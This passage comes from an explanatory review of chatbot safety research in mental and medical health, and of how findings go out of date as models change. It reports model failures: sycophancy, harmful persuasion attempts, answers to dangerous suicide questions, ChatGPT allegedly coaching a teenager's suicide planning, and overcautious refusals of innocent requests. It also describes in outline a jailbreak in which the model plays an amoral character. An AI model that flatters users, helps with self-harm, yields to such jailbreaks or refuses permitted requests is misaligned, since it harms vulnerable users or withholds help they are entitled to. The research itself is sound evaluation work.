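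*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao et al., 2025), a study led by Brown University, often appears in the same news coverage but has a different design. The researchers observed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months. The counsellors wrote prompts telling language models to act as therapists, tested the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions, met weekly to discuss the results, and revised the prompts. Three licensed psychologists then assessed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to clients' messages from public counselling transcripts.

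From these discussions and assessments, the researchers derived 15 kinds of ethical violation, such as reinforcing a client's harmful beliefs or breaking off when a client was in distress. They report no failure rate for any model, and could hardly have calculated one, because the instructions kept changing and the analysis drew on the counsellors' discussions rather than the content of their sessions. The list therefore has no percentage that could go out of date. But the researchers' claim that the risks persist across models can only refer to the seven they name, which range from GPT-3 to Llama 3.2.

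The table gives the dates of the four studies and the status of the tested models when each study appeared.

| Study | Testing | Publication | Models still on offer at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | September to December 2024, plus one answer in February 2025 | Preprint, July 2025 | All: GPT-4o as ChatGPT's paid default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash through an API, Llama as a download |
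| RAND team | Not given by the Associated Press | 26 August 2025 | All, through an API |
| Iftikhar and colleagues | May 2023 to October 2024 | October 2025 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku through an API, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 as downloads; GPT-3 and Claude 3 Sonnet retired |
| Jutla and colleagues | 28 and 29 August 2025 | Preprint, November 2025; journal, March 2026 | GPT-5 and GPT-4o through an API; unclear for "Free" |

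Most of the tested models had been superseded by the time the studies appeared, but few had been retired. Some were replaced shortly before publication or during the tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5 19 days before the suicide study came out. Meta switched the model on its website while Draelos and colleagues were collecting data, so 15 of their Llama answers came from Llama 3.0 and 207 from Llama 3.1.

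### Checking what a developer said at launch

Peer-reviewed studies that test a specific safety claim from a launch announcement seem to be rare. *Between Help and Harm*, published in June 2026, comes close. It compares five models' replies to messages from people in a mental-health crisis. Two of the models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, are compact versions of larger OpenAI models, and OpenAI's documentation describes the newer GPT-5 nano as having stronger safety measures. The researchers confirmed this, finding that GPT-5 nano handled the messages significantly more safely than GPT-4o mini. However, the claim was easy to confirm because "stronger" doesn't specify how much improvement to expect or for which kinds of messages.

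A numerical claim, such as OpenAI's figure of about 45% fewer factual errors for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, is a better target. To check it, researchers would have to put the same questions to both models under OpenAI's own conditions, including web search. If they left out web search and found a reduction of only 20%, they would learn something about GPT-5 but would not refute the claim.

Jutla and colleagues had much of the right design for checking a developer's launch claim. Three weeks after GPT-5 launched, they tested it and its predecessor on identical prompts, although their published summary does not refer to any particular claim by OpenAI. Researchers can make this kind of comparison only while they have access to both models, but the result remains valid afterward. A launch claim concerns two named models at a particular time, so if it was false then, a better model released the following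 year does not make it true. The finding also bears on how much to trust the developer's next announcement.

### When the developer says the model is out of date

Developers and commentators often object that a study tested old models. The columnist Kevin Roose did so with Oxford University's trial of chatbot health advice, as Axios reported. Written out in full, the objection is an argument with three premises:

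1. The developer has replaced the tested model.
2. The new model behaves differently on the point in question.
3. Only the behaviour of current models matters.

If all three are true, the study no longer matters. But each needs separate evidence, and a developer's announcement of a new model is evidence only for the first.

A model often remains available after it has been replaced. In late August 2025, Jutla and colleagues could still use GPT-4o in ChatGPT, although it was no longer the default for paid users. Other companies could build on it for longer. *Beyond Simulations* ran GPT-4o through OpenAI's API in the same set of tests as GPT-5.2, a model several releases newer. A health app may therefore use a model that ChatGPT no longer offers, and the app's users may have no way of finding out.

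Llama is an extreme case because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep using. Draelos and colleagues cite Meta's statements that people have downloaded Llama over a billion times and that numerous health technology start-ups have built on it. When Meta changed the model on its website, the copies on other companies' servers stayed the same. Llama also had the highest share of problematic answers in that study, so replacing it would have protected patients less than replacing any of the other models tested.

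In other cases the developer is right that a model is no longer available. Nobody outside OpenAI can use GPT-3 any more, and any results in the Brown study that depend on GPT-3 alone have no bearing on current products. On the day they publish, researchers could check with very little effort whether each product still uses the model.

Showing that the new model behaves differently takes more work, and developers often support this claim with data that only they hold. *AI in Psychotherapy* describes an October 2025 statement in which OpenAI compared its older and newer models on conversations about mental-health emergencies and reported that the newer one was less sycophantic and redirected users to help more often. OpenAI has access to the conversations of hundreds of millions of users, so its data may well be better than anything an academic could collect. But outsiders cannot check how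 the company chose the conversations or scored the answers.

Julia Powles, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a broader version of this complaint to Axios in February 2026, arguing that peer-reviewed studies are needed because "the only checks on AI system development are internal to the firms themselves". Taken literally, her statement is too strong, since the four studies above are outside checks, though late ones. But it would be accurate if everyone accepted that a new release makes all earlier findings obsolete. The developer decides when to release a model, so it could escape any outside study by releasing the next one, and at the current pace it would usually have done so before the study appeared.

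Independent tests sometimes support a developer's claim that its newer models behave better. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-4o in extended conversations about delusional beliefs, according to 404 Media. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, however, GPT-5 was at least as prone as GPT-4o to judge people's competence by their faces. A developer who makes this claim therefore has to show an improvement in the behaviour that the researchers tested, not just a higher score on a general benchmark.

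Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that AI companies spend their time producing models that respond to observed problems. If so, some old findings are out of date because developers acted on them, which would be a success for the research. A developer that announces it has fixed a fault also accepts that the fault existed.

### What old results are still needed for

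A chatbot's past behaviour matters to anyone trying to establish what happened to people who used it, although someone choosing a chatbot now only needs to know about current behaviour. On the day the suicide study appeared, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death over months of conversation. A court judging this claim needs to know how ChatGPT behaved during those months, which it can't learn from a safer model released in August.

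Doctors who look back through medical records also need documentation of how chatbots behaved. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, researchers searched the records of a large American health system for patients whose psychosis had worsened in connection with a chatbot. They noticed a high number of cases after the release of GPT-4o and pointed out that this coincided with documented sycophancy in that model, but said their study cannot establish that one caused the other. They could make the connection only because other people had documented how GPT-4o behaved.

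Such evidence may be impossible to produce afterwards, even if the model is still available. Researchers at Stanford University collected real conversations in which chatbots had encouraged delusions, most of them with GPT-4o, and ran GPT-4o on them again. It showed substantially fewer harmful behaviours than in the original transcripts. Part of the drop was expected, because the researchers had selected conversations that went badly, and an unusually bad conversation will tend to go better when repeated. The rest may come from differences in the system prompt, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations or the model snapshot. The researchers warn that their method may underestimate how often real products behave this way.

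Tests made through the public website have some extra value, because a researcher who tests a snapshot through the API may miss instructions and features that ordinary users get. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two routes and notes that researchers almost never test through chat interfaces, although people use these to talk to chatbots. Draelos and colleagues, and Jutla and colleagues, did test this way, so their results record chatbot behavior that later researchers may be unable to recreate.

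The record's usefulness depends on what the researchers publish. Draelos and colleagues promised to publish every question, answer and rating. Jutla and colleagues published the ratings but provide the prompts and answers only on request. Others can repeat the statistics with the ratings alone, but they need the answers to apply a different standard of what counts as inappropriate, or to check whether a particular kind of reply was already common in August 2025.

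### Old failure rates in the present tense

Developers have a legitimate complaint about how people report these studies. In October 2025, Brown University's *New study* (2025) announced that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards, although the last sessions with the counsellors had taken place a year earlier. NR Times' *Study reveals ethical risks of using AI for mental health* (2026) presented the work as new research in March 2026, when those sessions were 17 months old. It wrote that "the systems are not yet ready", which readers would naturally take to include the chatbot on their phone. The statement may be true of that chatbot, but the study cannot establish that.

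News reports can also leave out which model version was tested. The Associated Press report on the suicide study names only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. According to a later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, the ChatGPT model was GPT-4o mini. Without that detail, readers could not tell whether the results applied to GPT-5, which ChatGPT had just introduced. Axios made the Brown study look somewhat older than it was by listing GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku as examples of the tested models and omitting GPT-4.

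Old rates become more misleading when multiplied by current numbers of users. Draelos and colleagues note that 43 million Americans ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month, and calculate that even the lowest rate of unsafe answers, 5%, would mean over two million unsafe answers. The calculation depends on the rate from late 2024 still applying in July 2025 and on the test questions being typical. The rate could have changed in either direction. The researchers also deliberately chose questions that ask for advice, because these have the highest potential for harm, which probably makes the total too high.

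Researchers often acknowledge that their results may be out of date. Draelos and colleagues write that the proportion of unsafe answers has probably changed since their test, and that nobody can quickly repeat a manual test every time a developer updates a model. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, Jutla and colleagues acknowledge that at least two newer versions of ChatGPT had come out by the time their article appeared. Headlines rarely include such caveats. For example, PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* is in the present tense and has no date for the tests.

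Because of this mistake, someone in distress may avoid a chatbot that would now direct them to help, or choose one because it came out best in a comparison of models that no longer exist. A legislature may write rules against a fault that developers have fixed and overlook one introduced in the latest release. Good results go out of date too. The suicide study found that all three chatbots refused the most dangerous questions and that ChatGPT answered some of the others, but neither finding is evidence about the models that replaced those tested. Finlayson told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life", because someone may release a system the following week that invalidates the result.

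His description fits the conclusions people draw about current chatbots better than it fits the measurements. A single prompt test can show that a failure occurred, how often it occurred under the stated conditions and, if the researchers match those conditions to the developer's, whether a launch claim was true. Even a test that is only a few weeks old cannot give today's rate. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, physicians considered 30 of GPT-4o's 222 answers from late 2024 unsafe, but measuring ChatGPT's rate today would require a new test.

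## Repeated tests across model versions

The direct way to check whether an old result still holds is to run the same test on a newer model. Researchers have done this for several kinds of safety behaviour, mostly since 2025. In most of these repeats, the newer model still had the fault, but the failure rate had risen or fallen, sometimes by 30 percentage points or more. Nobody seems to have estimated how often safety findings still hold after a model update. That would require repeating a representative set of studies, and few have been repeated at all.

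### The ChatGPT drift study of 2023

The best-known repeated test is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. They sent the same questions to each snapshot through OpenAI's API, with a setting that kept random variation low.

The prime-number test already mentioned, in which half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, drew the most attention. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it usually answered only yes or no. Without that instruction, the two versions of GPT-4 were much closer in accuracy, at 59.6% and 51.0%, so most of the drop came from the newer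 version not following the instruction.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that readers had mistaken changed behaviour for lost capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that developers do not repeat it for an existing model. Developers regularly fine-tune models, which is cheaper and affects which capabilities a model displays. The first version of the drift study tested whether models could identify primes but used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

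Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers of their own, and the figures of 84% and 51% come from that revised version. They support the objection for June, when GPT-4 called almost 99% of all numbers composite, but only partly for March, when it recognised 70% of the composites as well as 98% of the primes. The two teams had chosen different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which more than half of the composites are even. The March version could probably spot the easy ones and guessed at the rest. The size of GPT-4's apparent decline therefore depends on the mix of numbers in the test.

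A second result shows how scoring can produce an apparent decline. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing dropped from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, up from 52% for the earlier version.

For the study's safety test, the researchers wrote 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, such as how to make money while breaking the law, and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. The researchers then added a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, which told the chatbot to play an amoral character. With it, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, and GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times.

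A safety test measures a model's behaviour, not its capability, so the drop from 21% to 5% is a real improvement even if GPT-4 knew as much in June as in March. But the 31% under the jailbreak shows that much of the harmful knowledge remained, and later fine-tuning could expose it again. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes OpenAI staff as writing in July that most measures had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse.

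Any repeated test needs to run the same model version twice to show how much of the difference between versions could be chance. Chen and colleagues did this by putting 1,506 opinion-poll questions to each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed.

### Harmful requests

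*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports a nearly exact repeat of a test on newer models. For this study by the data company Appen, 26 professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out help with illegal acts, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts included images. The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and later to a successor of each. Raters scored the answers for harm without knowing which model had produced them.

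GPT and Claude produced harmful content more often in the second round, and Pixtral less often. The paper also reports a slight improvement for Qwen, but its separate rates for text and images show practically no change. Only the direction of the other changes is usable, because the paper's figures for their size conflict. For example, the summary gives an increase of 8% for GPT, but the separate rates imply about 20 percentage points. The order of the four families stayed the same, with Claude safest and Pixtral most vulnerable.

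Part of the increase came from the newer GPT and Claude models refusing to answer much less often, because the raters scored a refusal as harmless. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same trade-off. The Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused many innocent requests, so Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less and warned that this could affect automated safety scores. Google's staff reviewed the answers behind the lower scores and judged nearly all of them to be false alarms or minor. Outside researchers who repeat only the harmful prompts would see the scores get worse but would not see that the model had become more useful for innocent requests.

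*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability. It tested successive open-weight models with ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, compliance with harmful requests stayed below 0.12%, and unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. The paper concludes that a single snapshot represents the safety of its family reasonably well. However, a compliance rate so close to zero cannot improve much, and a harder test might have revealed a difference. In both this study and the Appen study, the relative positions of developers' model families were more stable than the exact rates of individual models.

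Behaviour can also change between versions with the same name. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade a user of something harmful. Google replaced the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while the researchers were designing the test, so they have results for the March, May and June 2025 versions. The rate of attempts fluctuated across the three versions. For two of the most extreme topics, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, it was about 50 percentage points lower in the June version than in earlier ones. The researchers had reported their results to Google and take some credit for the improvement, but the order of events does not show what caused it.

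### Suicide and self-harm

*Beyond Simulations* re-ran four published safety tests on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In one of them, the share of harmful answers to prompts about suicide and self-harm was 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. The share also rose sharply and then partly fell for prompts about eating disorders and drug use. Both later models did worse than GPT-5, so it would have been wrong to assume from GPT-5's results that they were at least as safe. Two of the other tests had become too easy to be informative, because all three models passed nearly every item.

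The researchers were also testing their own chatbot, which could have biased the comparison between companies, but this conflict of interest does not explain why one OpenAI model did so much worse than another. They used the API without a system prompt, so people using ChatGPT may have seen different rates.

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, a RAND-led team (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reused the 30 questions from its 2025 suicide study. The team put each question 100 times to five models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, through the public websites and again through APIs. The models directly answered 4.6% of the most dangerous questions on the websites and 24.8% through the APIs. The main reassuring finding of 2025, that chatbots regularly refuse the riskiest questions, therefore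 held for the consumer websites but only partly for the models that other companies build on.

A second finding from 2025, that Gemini stood out for refusing even basic statistics about suicide, did not last. In 2026 Gemini answered 73.9% of all questions directly, more than any of the other chatbots except Claude. The two studies are not exactly comparable, since GPT-5.3 is not the direct successor of the GPT-4o mini tested earlier, but a reader who relied on the old ranking would now expect the wrong chatbot to be the most reticent. The team ran the repeat tests from 9 to 11 March 2026 but did not publish the results until 9 October, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

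### Sycophancy and bias

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored thousands of answers from each of three Gemini generations for sycophancy, with higher scores for more sycophantic answers. The averages were 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. Gemini 2.5 was clearly more sycophantic than the other two, which did not differ significantly. The overall effect was small by conventional standards because most of the increase occurred in particular categories of question and variants of the model. A study comparing Gemini 3.0 with only one earlier generation would have reported progress if that generation was 2.5, but not if it was 2.0.

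Models from different developers show little sign of becoming less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted models' sycophancy against their release dates and found no significant trend since 2024. Every model it tested gave users more arguments for their position than against it. In *FIGS* (September 2026), which tested eight models, GPT-6 Astra gave sycophantic answers in 27.4% of the relevant cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. The claim that chatbots in general tend to flatter people has so far held up through several generations of models.

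When the *FIGS* researchers used a system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first, the sycophancy rate dropped to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same instruction caused more of the opposite failure, which the paper calls paternalism. This short instruction changed the sycophancy rate by more than most model updates do, so rates from two tests are comparable only if both tests used the same system prompt.

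Good repeated tests of social bias are harder to find. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models associate Straattaal, a Dutch urban youth language, with names typical of people with a migration background. All of them did, most strongly GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the newer and larger models. The study compared different models at one time, so it cannot show that bias increased within any model family, but it gives reason to doubt that bias disappears as models improve.

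### Recorded medical mistakes

Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, checked which models repeat known mistakes. The researchers, at the company Lumos AI, had language models play both patient and doctor and had other models identify the doctor's errors. They turned 7,010 errors into short questions and put each to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both answered correctly, the software could write a harder version and try again. The team kept the 3,390 questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. Medical experts confirmed 215 of these, including four duplicates, and the team ran them on twelve models.

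GPT-4o answered 15% correctly, GPT-5 44%, GPT-5.1 39% and GPT-5.2 53%. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 may overstate the improvement, because the collection includes only cases that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, which put those two at a disadvantage. If some of their failures were bad luck, a successor would score higher on these cases without being any better. Because the collection leaves out cases that both models got right, the test can show which mistakes a newer model has fixed, but very few of the new ones it makes.

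GPT-4o, one of the twelve models, was older than the two used to select the cases. It was not used in the selection, yet it did far worse than GPT-5, which the selection put at a disadvantage. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is therefore more credible than the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which was also uneven. Of the 19 additional cases that GPT-5.2 got right, 11 were in cardiology. Both models scored 12 out of 25 on suicide and self-harm, and the score on drug interactions fell from 14 out of 24 with GPT-5 to 9 with GPT-5.2.

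The table brings these results together and adds the comparison of two small OpenAI models described earlier.

| Behaviour | Study | Models compared | What persisted | What improved or worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering sensitive questions | Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, March and June 2023 | Both remained open to a jailbreak | GPT-4 improved; GPT-3.5 got slightly worse |
| Harmful compliance | Ford and colleagues | Four models and their successors | Order of the families | GPT and Claude worsened; Pixtral improved; Qwen changed little |
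| Harmful compliance | *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* | Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | Very low harmful compliance | Slightly more unnecessary refusals |
| Harmful persuasion | *It's the Thought that Counts* | Three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Some attempts at persuasion | Large improvement on two extreme topics |
| Harmful answers on self-harm | *Beyond Simulations* | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | The fault itself | Worsened, then partly recovered |
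| Answers to suicide questions | Cantor and colleagues | Chatbots of the 2025 study and of March 2026 | Websites rarely answered the riskiest questions | Gemini lost its unusual caution |
| Replies to people in crisis | *Between Help and Harm* | GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano | Some risky replies | Improved |
| Sycophancy | *The Granularity Gap* | Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | The fault itself | Worsened, then recovered |
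| Bias against Straattaal speakers | *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* | Several models at one time | Bias in every model | Unknown, as no family was followed over time |
| Medical mistakes | Proniakin and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | About half of the recorded mistakes | Slightly worse, then better |

The share of rows in which a fault persisted is not a reliable estimate of how often faults persist in general, because researchers chose tests and models that interested them, and a repeat that found no change is probably harder to publish. Still, the rows suggest that it is safer to assume a fault remains in a newer version than to assume it occurs at the same rate. They also show that newer versions are not consistently safer or less safe, even when the same developer released them within a few months of each other.

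### Pooling results under one name

If versions differ this much, a review's average for "GPT-4" may not be accurate for any of them. The October 2026 exchange about the mental health review by Leung and colleagues concerned this problem. The review pooled four studies under GPT-4 and four under GPT-3.5. According to its abstract, GPT-4 had the higher pooled sensitivity, meaning it detected a larger share of the people who had the condition.

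Zhang argued that the review's pooled GPT-4 figure matches no system a clinician could use, because the review treated different versions as one intervention. A study that reported only "ChatGPT" was even harder to match to a version, because free users had also had access to GPT-4o since May 2024. Reviewers normally report the I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies is not due to chance, but it cannot show whether that variation comes from differences in model versions, patients or prompts.

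Pooling results from different snapshots can be badly misleading. In the prime-number tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 was far more accurate than GPT-3.5 in March (84% against 50%) and far less accurate in June (51% against 76%). A review that included one study of each snapshot would average about 68% for GPT-4 and 63% for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 would appear slightly better. With two June studies for every March study, the averages would be 62% and 67%, and the ranking would reverse although no model had changed. This is an extreme case from a narrow task, but pooling the self-harm results causes the same problem. Averaging the 12%, 44% and 29% under the name "GPT-5" gives 28%, which is close to the rate for GPT-5.2 only by coincidence.

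Johnson and colleagues replied that their pooled estimate was an average across several closely related models, and conceded that they had not formally tested whether GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5. They added that treatments in other health reviews are rarely identical either.

The comparison with drug trials helps them only up to a point, because reviewers can't group these studies by a version that the researchers never recorded, as they could group trials by a reported dose. As a partial remedy, Zhang suggested using publication dates to rule versions out, since a study published in September 2023 cannot have used a snapshot from that November. He also proposed checking whether the results change when reviewers treat studies with no recorded version separately. The reply does not include such an analysis, and with only four studies per model there would be little left to pool.

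### How large a bridging test must be

Repeating an entire study after each release is often too expensive. Researchers can instead run a bridging test, which is a small re-run of an earlier study on a successor model to check whether the main finding still holds. However, a small number of good answers proves very little.

Suppose an earlier study found unsafe answers to 15% of prompts. The developer releases a successor, and the researchers try 20 new prompts and get no unsafe answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

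upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 prompts without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or about 14%. The result is compatible with a failure rate almost as high as the old one, so it barely supports the claim that the developer fixed the problem. For 100 prompts without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.030, or 3%, which is good evidence of a large improvement. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives approximately the same bound.

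The 14% figure is generous because it is a one-sided bound, which allows for error in only one direction. The upper end of the more common two-sided 95% interval is about 17%, which is above the old rate. The old rate is also uncertain. If it came from 30 failures in 200 prompts, the true figure could easily have been 11%, and then the 20 clean answers would not show any improvement. One failure among the 20 would raise the one-sided bound to about 22%. To show that the rate has at least halved, from 15% to below 7.5%, researchers need 39 prompts without a failure.

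The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and representative of those in the original study. Asking one question 20 times does not meet the first condition. In *Beyond Simulations*, GPT-5.1 directly answered the six most dangerous suicide questions about 14% of the time, but nearly all of these answers were to one question, which it answered 81 times out of 100. Researchers who had asked only the other five, 100 times each, would have seen one direct answer in 500. The formula would have given them a very low upper bound, and they would have missed the fault.

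The second condition conflicts with the wish to test the most worrying cases. Iacono recommends choosing the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult items, important kinds of failure and safety-critical examples. This is a sensible way to look for remaining faults, but it doesn't estimate the overall failure rate. Researchers can compare the result with the old model's rate on the same cases, but not with the 15% for all prompts. If they choose only prompts that the old model failed, they run into the selection problem of the medical-mistakes study. Testing a random sample of the original type of prompt and a separate set of difficult ones would avoid both problems. Writing new prompts for the random sample also reduces the risk of testing the successor on published prompts that the developer used to train it.

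Nobody has yet shown that small bridging tests predict what a full repeat would find. Iacono lists this among the questions for future research.

### What others need in order to repeat a study

Repeating a test requires the original model or a known successor, the original prompts and the same scoring method. Researchers often discover too late that one of these is missing. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier work on gender bias, but the code of one study loaded several models from the original researchers' own computers, so the repeat could cover only one model family.

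Sometimes even the original researcher cannot be sure which model version was tested. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (Kolb, 2026) tested four models for sycophancy in advice on dementia care. Kolb names a dated GPT-5 snapshot but says it comes from the current version of his code and may not be the one he used in April 2026. For Mistral Large he used the label "latest", which can point to a different model later. All four models gave worse advice when the question signalled the answer the user wanted. Others could test newer models for the same pattern, but they could not be sure that a change in GPT-5's scores came from an update.

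Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test a named model without running a clinical trial or building a prediction model, a common case that existing guidelines do not cover. Its core items concern the test configuration. Authors should report the exact model and version, when they ran it, the prompts, the sampling temperature (which controls random variation), the reasoning mode, and any tools or additional software. The checklist is still a proposal. Readers can use it to find settings that a paper omitted, but not to determine whether a different setting would have changed the result.

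Iacono's six practices also cover what should happen after the test:

1. Say what kind of claim the paper makes, for example a dated observation or a statement about current products.
2. Publish the exact model, access route, test dates, system prompt, settings, tools, number of repetitions and method of scoring.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and system changes, and say which conclusions they might affect.
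4. For important claims that are likely to change, choose a small set of cases in advance to re-run on a successor.
5. Keep the original analysis as it was, and publish the re-run as a dated addition whatever it shows.
6. Say what will trigger the next update, and report results with the model and date instead of as facts about "language models".

The fifth practice matters for safety research in particular, because replacing the old failure rate would erase the record of what earlier users encountered.

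Current reporting falls well short of either proposal. As noted above, only 18.4% of full texts give a test date. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 21.2% of full texts on reasoning models report whether reasoning was switched on, a setting that can change a model's answers considerably. In Iacono's much smaller collection, 7 of 40 records identify the model precisely, and 3 of 40 clearly update their evidence with a successor model.

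Figures from medicine look better, partly because the definition is looser. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 67.8% of records naming a model family specify the version, with the share rising from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. But they also counted records that gave only an access date or a single setting, neither of which necessarily identifies a snapshot. Randomised trials had the lowest rate of the empirical designs, at half (29 of 58). Some of the other 29 may give the version in the full text, since the software checked only titles and abstracts.

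Better reporting makes it possible to repeat a test, but researchers still have to do it. In *Response to: Five methodological considerations*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2026) draw this lesson from their own work. They tested Claude 2 in February 2024 on judging the reliability of medical trials, included Claude 3 as a check, and published in 2025. They now recommend that researchers plan the re-evaluation before the first test and record the version, run date, prompts and data it will need.

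## Trials with human participants

A prompt test records what a chatbot writes but not what people do with the answer. To find that out, researchers run randomised trials, which assign participants by chance to work with or without a chatbot. Such trials are rare. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted 84 among the 11,628 medical records in their audit (0.7%). Across all topics, 2.5% of records had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, compared with only 0.7% of those on safety guardrails.

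Trials are also the slowest kind of study, because researchers must recruit volunteers, who need time to learn a task, try it, and sometimes fail and start again. But people's habits change more slowly than models do, so some of what a trial finds may still hold after the tested model is replaced. Researchers, journalists and OpenAI have disagreed about how much still holds, mainly over one trial of health advice.

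### The Oxford trial of health advice

Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, describe a randomised trial with 1,298 online participants selected to represent the UK adult population. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. Participants read a scenario and said what condition might explain the symptoms and where they should seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine.

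The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group did just as well on the action and better on the condition. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people who used search tools identified the condition in over 40% of cases, a difference that Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, calls statistically meaningful.

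Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint from The New York Times, that the scenarios were invented and that people may describe their own symptoms differently from those of a character. This limits what we can learn from the trial about real patients, regardless of the models' age.

The table lists the trial's dates beside the models' dates. The university's announcement calls the trial preregistered but does not give the registration date.

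| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May 2024 | Cohere, Meta and OpenAI release Command R+, Llama 3 and GPT-4o |
| Late 2024 | The trial takes place |
| By 10 July 2025 | The preprint is public |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which replaces GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default |
| 9 February 2026 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the article |
| By March 2026 | OpenAI says that it has phased out the model it had in the trial |

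GPT-4o was about half a year old when participants used it and 21 months old when the journal article appeared, so most of that time passed after the test. People who read the preprint in July 2025 were reading about the model that was then ChatGPT's default. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, published in a British Medical Association magazine, reported the same four percentages as the journal article seven months earlier. The preprint and the journal article describe the same study, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* refers to the journal article by the preprint's title.

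### Objections and replies

Kevin Roose objected that participants had worked with only three specific models. Axios, in reporting his objection, noted that newer versions had come out and that Command R+ was far less prominent than Claude or Gemini. Faster publication might have addressed the first point, but the trial would still have left out Claude and Gemini.

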